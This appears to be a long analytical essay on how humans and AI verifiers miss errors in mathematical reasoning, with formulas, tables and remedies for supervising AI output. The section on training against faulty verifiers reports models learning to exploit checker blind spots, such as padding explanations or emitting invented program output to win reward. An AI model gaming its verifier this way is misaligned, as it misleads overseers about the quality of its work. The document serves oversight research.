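People do no better when they check their own work. In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982), people caught 25 of the 56 errors they made while solving two statistics problems. About half of the errors they caught were computational. When people who thought aloud discovered a mistake, it was most often because a calculation had produced an extreme value. Checking for extreme values is sensible, but it would not have exposed any of the four wrong solutions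 that OpenAI's 2023 verifier accepted, because a probability of 1/6, two dogs, three repeating digits and a sum of 317 all look ordinary.

### Whether omissions are harder for people

Panko stresses in his reviews that people rarely notice omissions. In the 2000 paper, he reports that people found and corrected about half of the logical errors in Carl Martin Allwood's 1984 study of mathematical problem solving, and that the rate for omissions is "much lower still", though he gives no figure. In the 2016 paper, he adds that people are especially poor at detecting omissions that come from misunderstanding the situation.

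People also often make omission errors. In one of Panko's experiments, students had to work out the cost of building two walls. According to the instructions, two people would build each wall in three eight-hour days, or 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours of labor. Many students left out one of the three numbers. Omissions made up 53% of all errors in that experiment and 31% in another. Panko blames the wording of the task for the higher figure.

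Anderson's results point the other way. Of the 15 errors, people found the omitted variable most often, at 58%. One explanation is that the formula was still there to inspect, and a reader who knows its purpose can check whether anything is missing. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, describes a harder case, in which a company has ten important costs but the spreadsheet has rows for only nine. Nothing in the nine rows is wrong, and no blank row marks the missing cost. Panko is discussing software that checks spreadsheets, but a person reading cell by cell has the same difficulty.

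The evidence fits the claim that people miss an omission when nothing on the page prompts them to look for the absent item, but it doesn't support a general rule that omissions are harder for people to find than false statements. Verifiers showed a similar split in Socratic-PRMBench, where most did better with a missing part of a problem than with a missing earlier result. Neither Anderson's study nor Panko's reviews compare an omission with a false statement of the same size in the same place, which a real test would require.

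### What people miss in proofs and papers

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, asked eight undergraduates to judge four student-written arguments for the theorem that if 3 divides n² then 3 divides n. Without help, the undergraduates did no better than chance. They tended to focus more on surface features, such as algebraic notation and calculations, than on whether the argument held together.

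Mathematicians do much better but don't always agree. When Weber (2008) gave the same four arguments to eight research mathematicians, all eight agreed about two of them. One dissented on the third and two on the fourth, for a total of three dissenting verdicts out of 32. Some of this disagreement may be about how much detail a proof needs rather than an overlooked error.

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of undergraduates and mathematicians as they read proofs. Undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features. Mathematicians looked back and forth more between consecutive lines, which Inglis and Alcock interpret as an effort to work out the unstated reason why one line follows from the last. To check such a step, a reader has to notice that it needs a reason, guess which reason the writer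 had in mind, and decide whether it is valid. A reader who doesn't notice that a reason is needed will accept the gap without considering it.

LLM judges have similar trouble with tidy proofs whose central argument fails. In other research that Inglis and Alcock review, school pupils expected teachers to give the best marks to algebraic arguments, even nonsensical ones. Successful undergraduates seldom accepted a list of examples as a proof, but many accepted invalid deductive arguments. LLM judges may not have learned this habit from people, because any grader that finds logic harder to check than layout will give layout too much weight.

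Reviewers of scientific papers miss even more. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analyzed a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, the researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each one. The average reviewer reported about three of the nine major errors. Reviewers probably noticed more than they reported, because someone who has found enough errors to reject a paper has little reason to list the rest.

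### When several people miss the same error

A group of checkers should catch nearly everything if its members miss different errors. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students looked for eight planted errors alone and then met in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. The groups found no new errors when they met, so 83% is essentially the share that at least one member had already found.

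If each student had an independent 63% chance of finding each error, a group of three would have found 95%:

1 − 0.37³ = 0.95

The groups fell well short of this because students tended to miss the same errors, which can happen without a shared misconception if some errors are harder to find than others. For example, if each student has a 96% chance of finding each error in the easier half and a 30% chance of finding each one in the harder half, individuals average 63% and groups of three find 83%, exactly as in the experiment. This happens even though one student missing a given error doesn't make another more likely to miss it. Software inspection follows the same pattern. In a 1997 study that Panko cites in the 2007 paper, individuals found 23% of planted errors and groups of three found 44%, but the groups would have found 54% if their members' misses had been independent.

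The same problem arises in comparing people with verifiers, so a count of shared misses means little until researchers have allowed for difficulty.

### People and verifiers on the same categories

Only PRMBench directly compares people and verifiers across types of error. Song and colleagues asked three volunteers, each with a bachelor's degree or the equivalent, to grade 450 of its solutions, 50 from each of the nine categories. The table gives the volunteers' PRMScores in the eight categories that contain errors. It also ranks those categories from hardest (1) to easiest (8) for the volunteers, the open PRMs and the four proprietary critics.

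| Category | Human score | Rank, people | Rank, PRMs | Rank, critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 80.2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Misapplied theory | 81.3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Missing conditions | 81.6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Circularity | 81.7 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Subtly altered statement | 82.1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| False statement | 84.8 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Confident falsehood | 86.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

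The rank correlation with people, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.83 for PRMs and about 0.55 for critics. Leaving out redundancy and circularity, which are partly matters of style, lowers these figures to 0.77 and 0.43. Both PRM figures are well above the zero correlation between Anderson's inspectors and their software.

The ranking of the human scores is uncertain. The scores span only six points, and each is based on 50 solutions containing about 100 wrong steps. A rough calculation suggests that luck alone could move a score by two points in either direction, enough to reorder most of the table. Misapplied theory and altered statements, ranked second and fifth, are less than a point apart. Each volunteer also graded three whole categories, so every human score comes from one person. If the most careful volunteer was assigned contradictions and confident falsehoods, those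 categories would look easy for people in general.

People and critics differed most on misapplied theory, which was the second hardest category for people but the sixth hardest for critics. One possible reason is that large language models have learned the conditions of many theorems, while volunteers with bachelor's degrees may not know them. This is only a guess, because each category had one grader.

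People scored 81.6 for missing conditions and 84.8 for false statements. This 3.2-point gap is small, though in the direction Panko would expect. For the proprietary critics, the gap was nearly 11 points. If the human figures are roughly right, missing conditions are a much more serious weakness for models than for people.

Even a perfect correlation between people's and verifiers' miss rates across error categories wouldn't show that they miss the same errors. Suppose a person and a verifier grade the same 100 omissions and 100 arithmetic slips, and each misses 40 of the omissions and 10 of the slips. The number of omissions they both miss could be anything from 0 to 40, with 16 expected if their misses are independent.

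### People and models checking the same work

Some early evidence about individual errors comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), in which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticize computer code. Its training data included bugs that contractors had deliberately inserted. CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, mostly in tasks that did not involve code.

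CriticGPT was trained on human judgments of its criticisms, so a model can learn from people and still catch errors that people have passed. This counts against the strict view that verifiers inherit all their labellers' blind spots. The number of errors that both people and the model missed is unknown, because an error that neither found couldn't be counted. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they helped mainly by rejecting false alarms.

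*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compares human and model grading of mathematical proofs. It uses 30 students' answers to the hardest proof question, which had five parts, on an assignment in an undergraduate computer science course at a private US institution. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and OpenAI's o3-mini each graded every answer by choosing from a list of descriptions of its quality. The model had the instructor's solution. Two copies of the model separately graded each part, and a third chose between their grades.

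| Graders compared | Agreement on quality of solution, all parts | Agreement on the last part |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate and undergraduate assistants | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Graduate assistants and o3-mini | 67.3% | 33.3% |
| Undergraduate assistants and o3-mini | 62.7% | 33.3% |

When the two assistants disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error. When the model disagreed with an assistant, it had often correctly identified a mistake but given a lower grade for it than the assistant had. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip and for taking a different approach from the instructor's. LLM judges have mostly been too generous in tests on proofs written by models. They may be too harsh on students' proofs because students leave more unsaid.

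The assistants' disagreements show that at least some human misses are individual lapses that a second person would catch. Errors that both assistants missed do not appear as disagreements. Mahinpei and colleagues do not report how often the model caught these errors, which is the figure that would matter most here.

The percentages are also not corrected for chance agreement, which is high when most answers deserve the same grade. Agreement on the first part of the question was at least 96.7% for every pair, most likely because nearly all the students got it right.

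In a second experiment, 13 other teaching assistants ranked feedback on the same answers without knowing who had written it. In the 81 cases where both human graders had written comments, the assistants ranked the model's comments first 28 times, the graduate's 25 times, the undergraduate's 15 times, and the option of writing their own from scratch 13 times. They found the model's comments useful for answers with major errors but too long for answers that were basically right. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that a model might point out possible problems and leave the grade to a person. This resembles the arrangement with CriticGPT, but the experiment measured which comments the assistants preferred, not whether the comments helped them find more errors.

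### Measuring shared misses

Suppose a person and a verifier check the same 200 wrong steps. The person misses 40, and the verifier misses 60, including 24 that the person also misses.

| | Verifier misses | Verifier catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person misses | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Person catches | 36 | 124 | 160 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

They give the same verdict on 24 + 124 = 148 steps, or 74%. That sounds like a lot, but most of it comes from both being right most of the time. If their misses were independent, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 62%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the same basic formula that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* applies to pairs of models:

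kappa = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.32

A verifier that misses 60 of 200 errors can't agree perfectly with a person who misses 40, so their kappa can't exceed 0.74. It is often clearer to compare the number of misses they share with the number expected by chance, which is 40 × 60 / 200 = 12. They share 24, twice as many. The verifier catches 70% of all the errors but only 40% of those the person missed.

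Some of this excess will be due to difficulty. Suppose 50 of the 200 errors are hard and 150 are easy.

| Errors | Number | Person misses | Verifier misses | Shared, if independent | Shared, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 150 | 15 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| Hard | 50 | 25 | 30 | 15 | 19 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 60 | 18 | 24 |

Allowing for difficulty raises the expected number of shared misses from 12 to 18, which halves the apparent excess. Only the remaining six misses need another explanation, such as inherited labels. If people and verifiers had shared only the expected 18 misses, kappa would still have been 0.16, so a positive kappa does not by itself show that they share a blind spot.

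### An experiment on individual errors

Song and colleagues may already have the data for a first attempt at this comparison. They ran the PRMs on all of PRMBench, including the 450 solutions that the volunteers graded, so someone could match the verdicts step by step. But the numbers are small. If a volunteer misses 20 of 100 wrong steps in a category and a PRM misses 50, we would expect 10 shared misses by chance, and any count from 6 to 14 would be consistent with chance.

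A good experiment would need several hundred errors of each type. With 400 errors, a person who misses 20% and a verifier that misses 30% would both miss about 24 of them by chance, and an overlap of more than about 31 would be hard to explain by chance. The errors should include planted ones and ones that models made on their own, because planted errors poorly predicted how spreadsheet software performed.

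Researchers would also have to identify the errors without relying on human graders. When experts decide which steps are wrong, as they did for ProcessBench, a wrong step that they all overlook is labeled correct. A verifier that accepts the step is then scored as right, so the results don't show the errors that both humans and verifiers miss. Planting errors avoids this problem because the researchers know where they are. For natural errors, a proof checker or an independent recalculation could settle many doubtful steps.

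Several people should check each solution, marking the first wrong step and recording how long the check took. They should see the final answer only if the verifier does. The set should include enough sound solutions that rejecting everything would be a poor strategy. If two solutions differ only in the kind of error, no one should see both, because comparing them could reveal the error.

The hardest part is allowing for how difficult each error is to spot. Measuring this by the share of other people who miss the error would hide what the experiment is looking for. If everyone makes the same miscount, it will be classed as very difficult, and the shared misses will seem to need no further explanation.

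A better approach is to keep the people and the errors the same and change only the verifier. Researchers could train two identical models on the same solutions, one with human step labels and the other with labels from formal proof checkers, then set the cutoffs so that both miss the same number of errors. Suppose each misses 120 of 400 errors, but the first shares 44 misses with a typical person and the second shares 30. The errors are equally hard for the people in both comparisons, so the 14 extra shared misses would be good evidence that the first verifier learned human blind spots from its labels. If both verifiers shared about the same number of misses with people, blind spots learned from human labels would explain little of the overlap.

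The same set of errors could test the other two explanations. If critics and people share misses because they don't work through the steps fully, giving a critic more time to check should reduce those misses, and it would be worth giving people more time too. If blind spots come mainly from how verifiers are built, two verifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels should share more misses with each other than either does with people. The results may well differ by type of error, with longer checking catching miscounts but not missing cases, so researchers should report shared misses separately for each type.

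## What shared and separate blind spots mean for supervising AI

When a person and a verifier both check an AI system's work, an error gets through only if both miss it. The chance of that depends on how many errors each one misses and how often they miss the same ones.

### How often an error gets past both

Suppose the person misses a share h of all wrong steps and the verifier misses a share v. If their misses are independent, both miss h × v of the wrong steps. Otherwise the calculation needs a term for correlation. Score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, so that the product of the two scores is 1 only for a shared miss. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability h has a standard deviation of √(h(1 − h)). This gives

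both miss = h × v + ρ × √(h(1 − h) × v(1 − v))

If a person misses 20% of errors and a verifier misses 30%, the first term is 6% and the square root is 18.3%. A correlation of 0.5 therefore raises the share of errors that both miss from 6% to about 15%.

| Correlation | Both miss | Share of the person's misses that the verifier catches | Verifier's miss rate as the person would measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
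| 0 | 6% | 70% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 47% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 24% | 19% |
| 0.76 (the maximum) | 20% | 0% | 13% |

The last column applies when the person decides which steps count as wrong. Errors the person misses are then not counted, and if the correlation is positive, the verifier is more likely to miss those errors than others. At a correlation of 0.5, a verifier that misses 30% of errors appears to miss only 19%. The higher the correlation, the more errors both miss, and the more a developer who tests the verifier against human review will overrate it. The real correlation is unknown because the available comparison of people and verifiers is by kind of error, not by individual error.

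The formula applies when the person checks every step and either checker can reject one. To save time, a developer might show the person only the steps that the verifier flags. An error then survives if either of them misses it, which happens 44% of the time if their misses are independent and 35% at a correlation of 0.5. Overlap between their misses therefore reduces the number of errors that survive, but this arrangement still lets through far more than having the person check everything. The person would probably miss fewer than 20% of the errors that the verifier flagged, but the 30% that the verifier misses would get through however careful the person was.

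### What each explanation implies for pairing

The cause of a shared miss makes no difference to how many errors get through, but it does affect what would reduce them.

If verifiers learn their blind spots from human labels, a verifier trained on those labels will help least with the errors people miss, and more labels from similar people won't change that. A verifier trained on labels from a formal proof checker could help a person more, even if it missed more errors overall. For example, if the person missed 20% of errors and this verifier missed 40%, only 8% would get past both, provided their misses were independent. A verifier trained on human labels that missed 30% would let 15% past the pair if the correlation between its misses and the person's were 0.5.

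If blind spots come from automatic labels and training data, the errors people miss should be largely unrelated to the ones verifiers miss, and the joint miss rate should be close to 6%. Pairing people with verifiers would help most in this case, while adding a second verifier built the same way would help little. Verifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels tend to accept wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer, so people should read some high-scoring solutions with right answers as well as the ones the verifier doubts.

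If verifiers miss errors in reasoning they can't work out themselves, some errors will be hard for everyone to catch, and pairing will help least on the hardest work. Stronger verifiers should help, but the models they check are also getting stronger. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge answers to grade-school problems from Qwen models of increasing size. It accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion parameters. The rates for the three largest models were too close to tell apart. Larger models make fewer errors, but their remaining errors seem more convincing. Gupta and Joshi report a similar result from another study, in which the share of wrong answers a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the solver improved.

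Replacing the verifier worked well in Rajput and colleagues' tests, but the new verifier also rejected some right answers. On harder problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of a small Qwen model's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, though only 39% were wrong. Together, these figures imply that it rejected roughly one right answer in seven.

### How selection concentrates a blind spot

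Developers often use a verifier to choose among many solutions, and this changes which errors people see. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to a hard problem, and the verifier catches nearly all errors except miscounts.

| Kind of solution | Written | Share the verifier accepts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 95% | 19.0 |
| Ordinary error | 72 | 5% | 3.6 |
| Miscount | 8 | 60% | 4.8 |
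| Total | 100 | | 27.4 |

The verifier raises the share of right solutions from 20% to 69% and misses only 10.5% of the wrong ones. But miscounts make up 10% of all wrong solutions and 57% of the wrong ones it accepts. Someone who knew only the miss rate would not expect most of the surviving errors to be of a kind that was rare before filtering.

Suppose a person then reviews the accepted solutions. A reviewer who misses 20% of both kinds of error leaves about 1.7 wrong solutions out of the original 100. A reviewer who misses 20% of ordinary errors but 60% of miscounts leaves 3.6, more than twice as many, and four in five of those contain a miscount. Before selection, the two reviewers would have looked almost equally good, with overall miss rates of 20% and 24%.

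Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that verifier guidance became less useful as the number of attempts grew. Using 7-billion-parameter models, they compared generating complete solutions independently with a search in which a verifier scored partial solutions at each step and only the best were continued. On grade-school problems, search guided by a PRM solved over 20 percentage points more problems than independent attempts when each method produced one solution. With 32 solutions, it was about 5 points behind, and on the harder MATH problems it was nearly 30 points behind.

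Searches failed because the verifiers ranked every promising partial solution too low, so the search abandoned all of them. In searches guided by a model trained to predict the final outcome, at least 77% of the failures happened this way. Ranking good partial solutions too low is a different fault from accepting miscounts. The measure also favors independent attempts because it counts a problem as solved if any solution is right, even if no one picks that solution out. The experiment therefore supports only the general point that the more a system relies on a faulty verifier to select solutions, the more the verifier's faults determine the results.

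### Training against a faulty verifier

Training repeats this selection many times. As a simple model, suppose that in each round the solver writes each kind of solution in proportion to its share of the solutions the verifier accepted in the previous round. Starting from the same 100 solutions, three rounds raise the share of right solutions from 20% to 91%. Ordinary errors fall from 72% to less than 0.1%, but miscounts go from 8% to 9%. Because nearly every remaining error is a miscount, the unchanged verifier's overall miss rate rises from 10.5% to almost 60%.

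Egashira and colleagues saw this kind of rise in their arithmetic experiments. When the checker accepted answers close to the true one, the share of wrong answers it accepted climbed to nearly 100% by about step 50 of training. They also tried a checker that accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but their accuracy stalled. When it was "python", they began to write program-like text with invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. A checker that consistently rejected right answers in a certain format only delayed learning, because the models could stop using that format.

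A task outside mathematics gave a similar result. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked an action. A program could work out exactly which facts determined each decision, so the researchers always knew how good an explanation was. During training, they scored the explanations using verifiers with various faults. Among verifiers equally likely to rank a worse explanation above a better one, those that scored explanations too high did more harm than those that scored them too low.

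One of the overly lenient verifiers checked whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only three mattered. The verifier's scores rose while the true quality of the explanations fell.

The direction of this result held when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with different software and models, but its size did not. Some over-strict verifiers misranked explanations more often, and so left models with true scores as low as the over-generous ones did. The evidence on random errors is mixed. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on grade-school problems in which random false alarms did more damage than random misses, while Gupta and Joshi describe one on computer code with the opposite result. The reason to worry more about misses than false alarms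 applies mainly when the misses follow a pattern that a model can learn to produce.

A developer who measures quality only with the verifier may not notice that retraining has made a model worse. Rajput and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check a small Qwen model, replaced each rejected answer with one from a stronger model, and retrained the small model on the replacements. The verifier's estimate of how many answers reaching users would be wrong stayed at about 3%, while the true figure varied between 14% and 32%. The retraining had made the small model worse, which the developer could have discovered only by comparing answers with the correct solutions.

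### Which remedies reach which errors

Different remedies work on different errors. The table sets out what each should be able to catch.

| Remedy | Miscounts and false calculations | Missing cases and conditions | Misread questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recounting by program | Yes, if a program can compute the value | Only if the program generates the cases itself | No |
| Formal proof checking | Yes | Yes, within the formal statement | No |
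| Several unlike verifiers | Any that at least one verifier catches | The same, but most verifiers are weak here | Sometimes |
| Debate between models | If a debater finds the error | If a debater names what is missing | If a debater goes back to the question |
| Audits with hidden answers | Show how often the verifier misses them | Only if the omission changes the answer | Yes, if the answer changes |

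Checking the answers with short programs would have exposed all four wrong solutions that OpenAI's 2023 verifier accepted. Such programs can list every exchange of balls, test the value of x, carry out the long division and calculate the sequence up to the 975th term. The weak point is translating the question into a program. If the person or model writing it forgets a case, the program will confirm the wrong count.

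Programmed checks can have their own blind spots. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four programs that compare a model's final answer with the correct one. One program rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct value was below 10,000 but accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more, because it allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, which at 10,000 is exactly 1. The other three programs rejected every off-by-one answer.

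This fault matters because miscounting typically produces answers that are off by one. There are 19,001 whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 inclusive, but a solver who subtracts the endpoints gets 19,000. A checker with this tolerance would accept that answer. It would reject the same mistake with the numbers from 8 to 20, so testing the checker on small examples would not reveal the problem. Requiring whole-number answers to match exactly would fix it.

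Programs that compare answers are more likely to make the opposite mistake, rejecting right answers because of their format. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on competition problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A developer could therefore trust the program's acceptances and have its rejections checked again, at least where answers are short enough to compare.

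### Formal proofs and the withdrawn manuscripts

Formal proof checking catches more kinds of error than recounting does. A program such as Lean verifies that every step follows from earlier ones and rejects a proof by cases that leaves out a case. Formal checking is the only remedy in the table that reliably catches omissions inside an argument, which learned verifiers are especially bad at detecting.

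Lean checks only the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem. Someone who accidentally states a theorem about odd multiples of 4 can prove anything about them, because there are none. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five collections of formal problems that produced 4,833 findings, including empty statements of this kind and statements that nobody could prove. They also describe a system that automatically translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were right.

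A person still has to compare the formal statement with the question and may overlook a missing condition, but has much less to read. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) discusses a 199-page paper by an OpenAI model, which proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard library definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mismatch.

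That paper was one of 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. The company withdrew three of them the next day because of a single sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent manuscripts used.

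A sign error is a small, local mistake, like the lost x terms in the dog-walking problem. A complete formal proof could not have contained it, because Lean would have rejected the step. A numerical check might also have found it, if someone could calculate the affected quantity in a simple case. Leech and colleagues write that 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs, and that fourteen other manuscripts needed repairs, which they consider normal for work at this level. OpenAI's release announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions Lean but no learned verifier, so the withdrawals are not evidence that a learned verifier accepted the error.

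The case does show that the number of errors can be a poor guide to the damage they do, since one wrong sign invalidated three manuscripts. Miss rates count all errors equally. When time for checking is limited, it makes sense to start with results that other work depends on. The same release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. This proof relies on two other new results from the release, so an error in either could undermine it even if people had checked the 62 pages carefully.

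### Combining verifiers and having models debate

Most AI work has no formal version, and using several verifiers is easier to arrange. The gain depends on how different they are. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language model judges carry only about two votes' worth of independent information. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, the usual formula is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

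Two effective votes from nine judges correspond to a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. At that correlation, a hundred judges would provide only 2.2 effective votes, so adding more judges of the same kind is close to useless.

Verifiers that work in different ways can be a better combination. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which verifiers that write out a judgment were fooled by simple text patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers that only output a score resisted them. Score-only verifiers have their own weaknesses, such as rewarding how a solution looks. If a developer rejects whatever either verifier rejects, a wrong solution has to get past both, but false alarms also add up. Two verifiers that each reject 10% of right solutions could together reject up to 20%.

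Debate should be easier for the person than checking a solution unaided. Two models argue about whether the solution is right, and the person decides which has the better case. For the sequence problem, one debater would only need to point out that the thirteenth term is 420, not 211. The person could confirm this in seconds, even if they wouldn't have thought to check that term themselves. Debate should be particularly useful for omissions, because a debater can name the missing item.

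Debate can't reveal an error that neither the debaters nor the person would find. If the debaters are no better at finding errors than the verifier in the first example, debate can't bring the joint miss rate below 15% at a correlation of 0.5. A debater may also win with a persuasive objection to a correct step, or talk the person out of a valid objection. Debate therefore works best when the person can check each disputed point directly, as with a term in a list, and less well when the dispute is over whether a long argument is sound as a whole.

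### Audits with hidden answers

An audit can reveal a blind spot that the verifier's own scores would hide, though it doesn't correct individual errors. Rajput and colleagues chose problems with known answers and gave the verifier each question and the model's working. They kept the answer key out of both training and checking, so the verifier worked under the same conditions as it would on problems without known answers. They then compared its verdicts with the key to count the wrong answers it had accepted.

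This design has a gap for step verifiers, because it counts a solution as right even if it reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. An audit should also include solutions with planted errors of known types, and some naturally flawed solutions that experts or a proof checker have examined. It should check accepted solutions separately, because some errors can be more common among them. In the selection example, miscounts make up 8% of the solutions the model writes but 18% of those the verifier accepts.

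Arunkumar and colleagues recommend auditing a verifier before training a model against it. In their audit, they used pairs of explanations whose quality they knew, and measured how often the verifier chose the worse one and whether its scores were too high or too low. A verifier that checked only the final decision did no better than chance at choosing between explanations. A language model judge chose the worse explanation 9% of the time and scored slightly too low on average, and training against it did no measurable harm. If a developer has to choose between a verifier that is too strict and one that is too lenient, they suggest leaning towards the strict one.

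Auditing a verifier once isn't enough, because the solver changes during training. Gupta and Joshi point out that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of responses, which may understate how often a solver in training will produce errors that the verifier accepts. A developer should repeat the audit on work from the latest version of the solver and report the miss rate for each type of error. A rising miss rate for one type, even while the overall error rate falls, would suggest that the solver is learning to exploit a blind spot.
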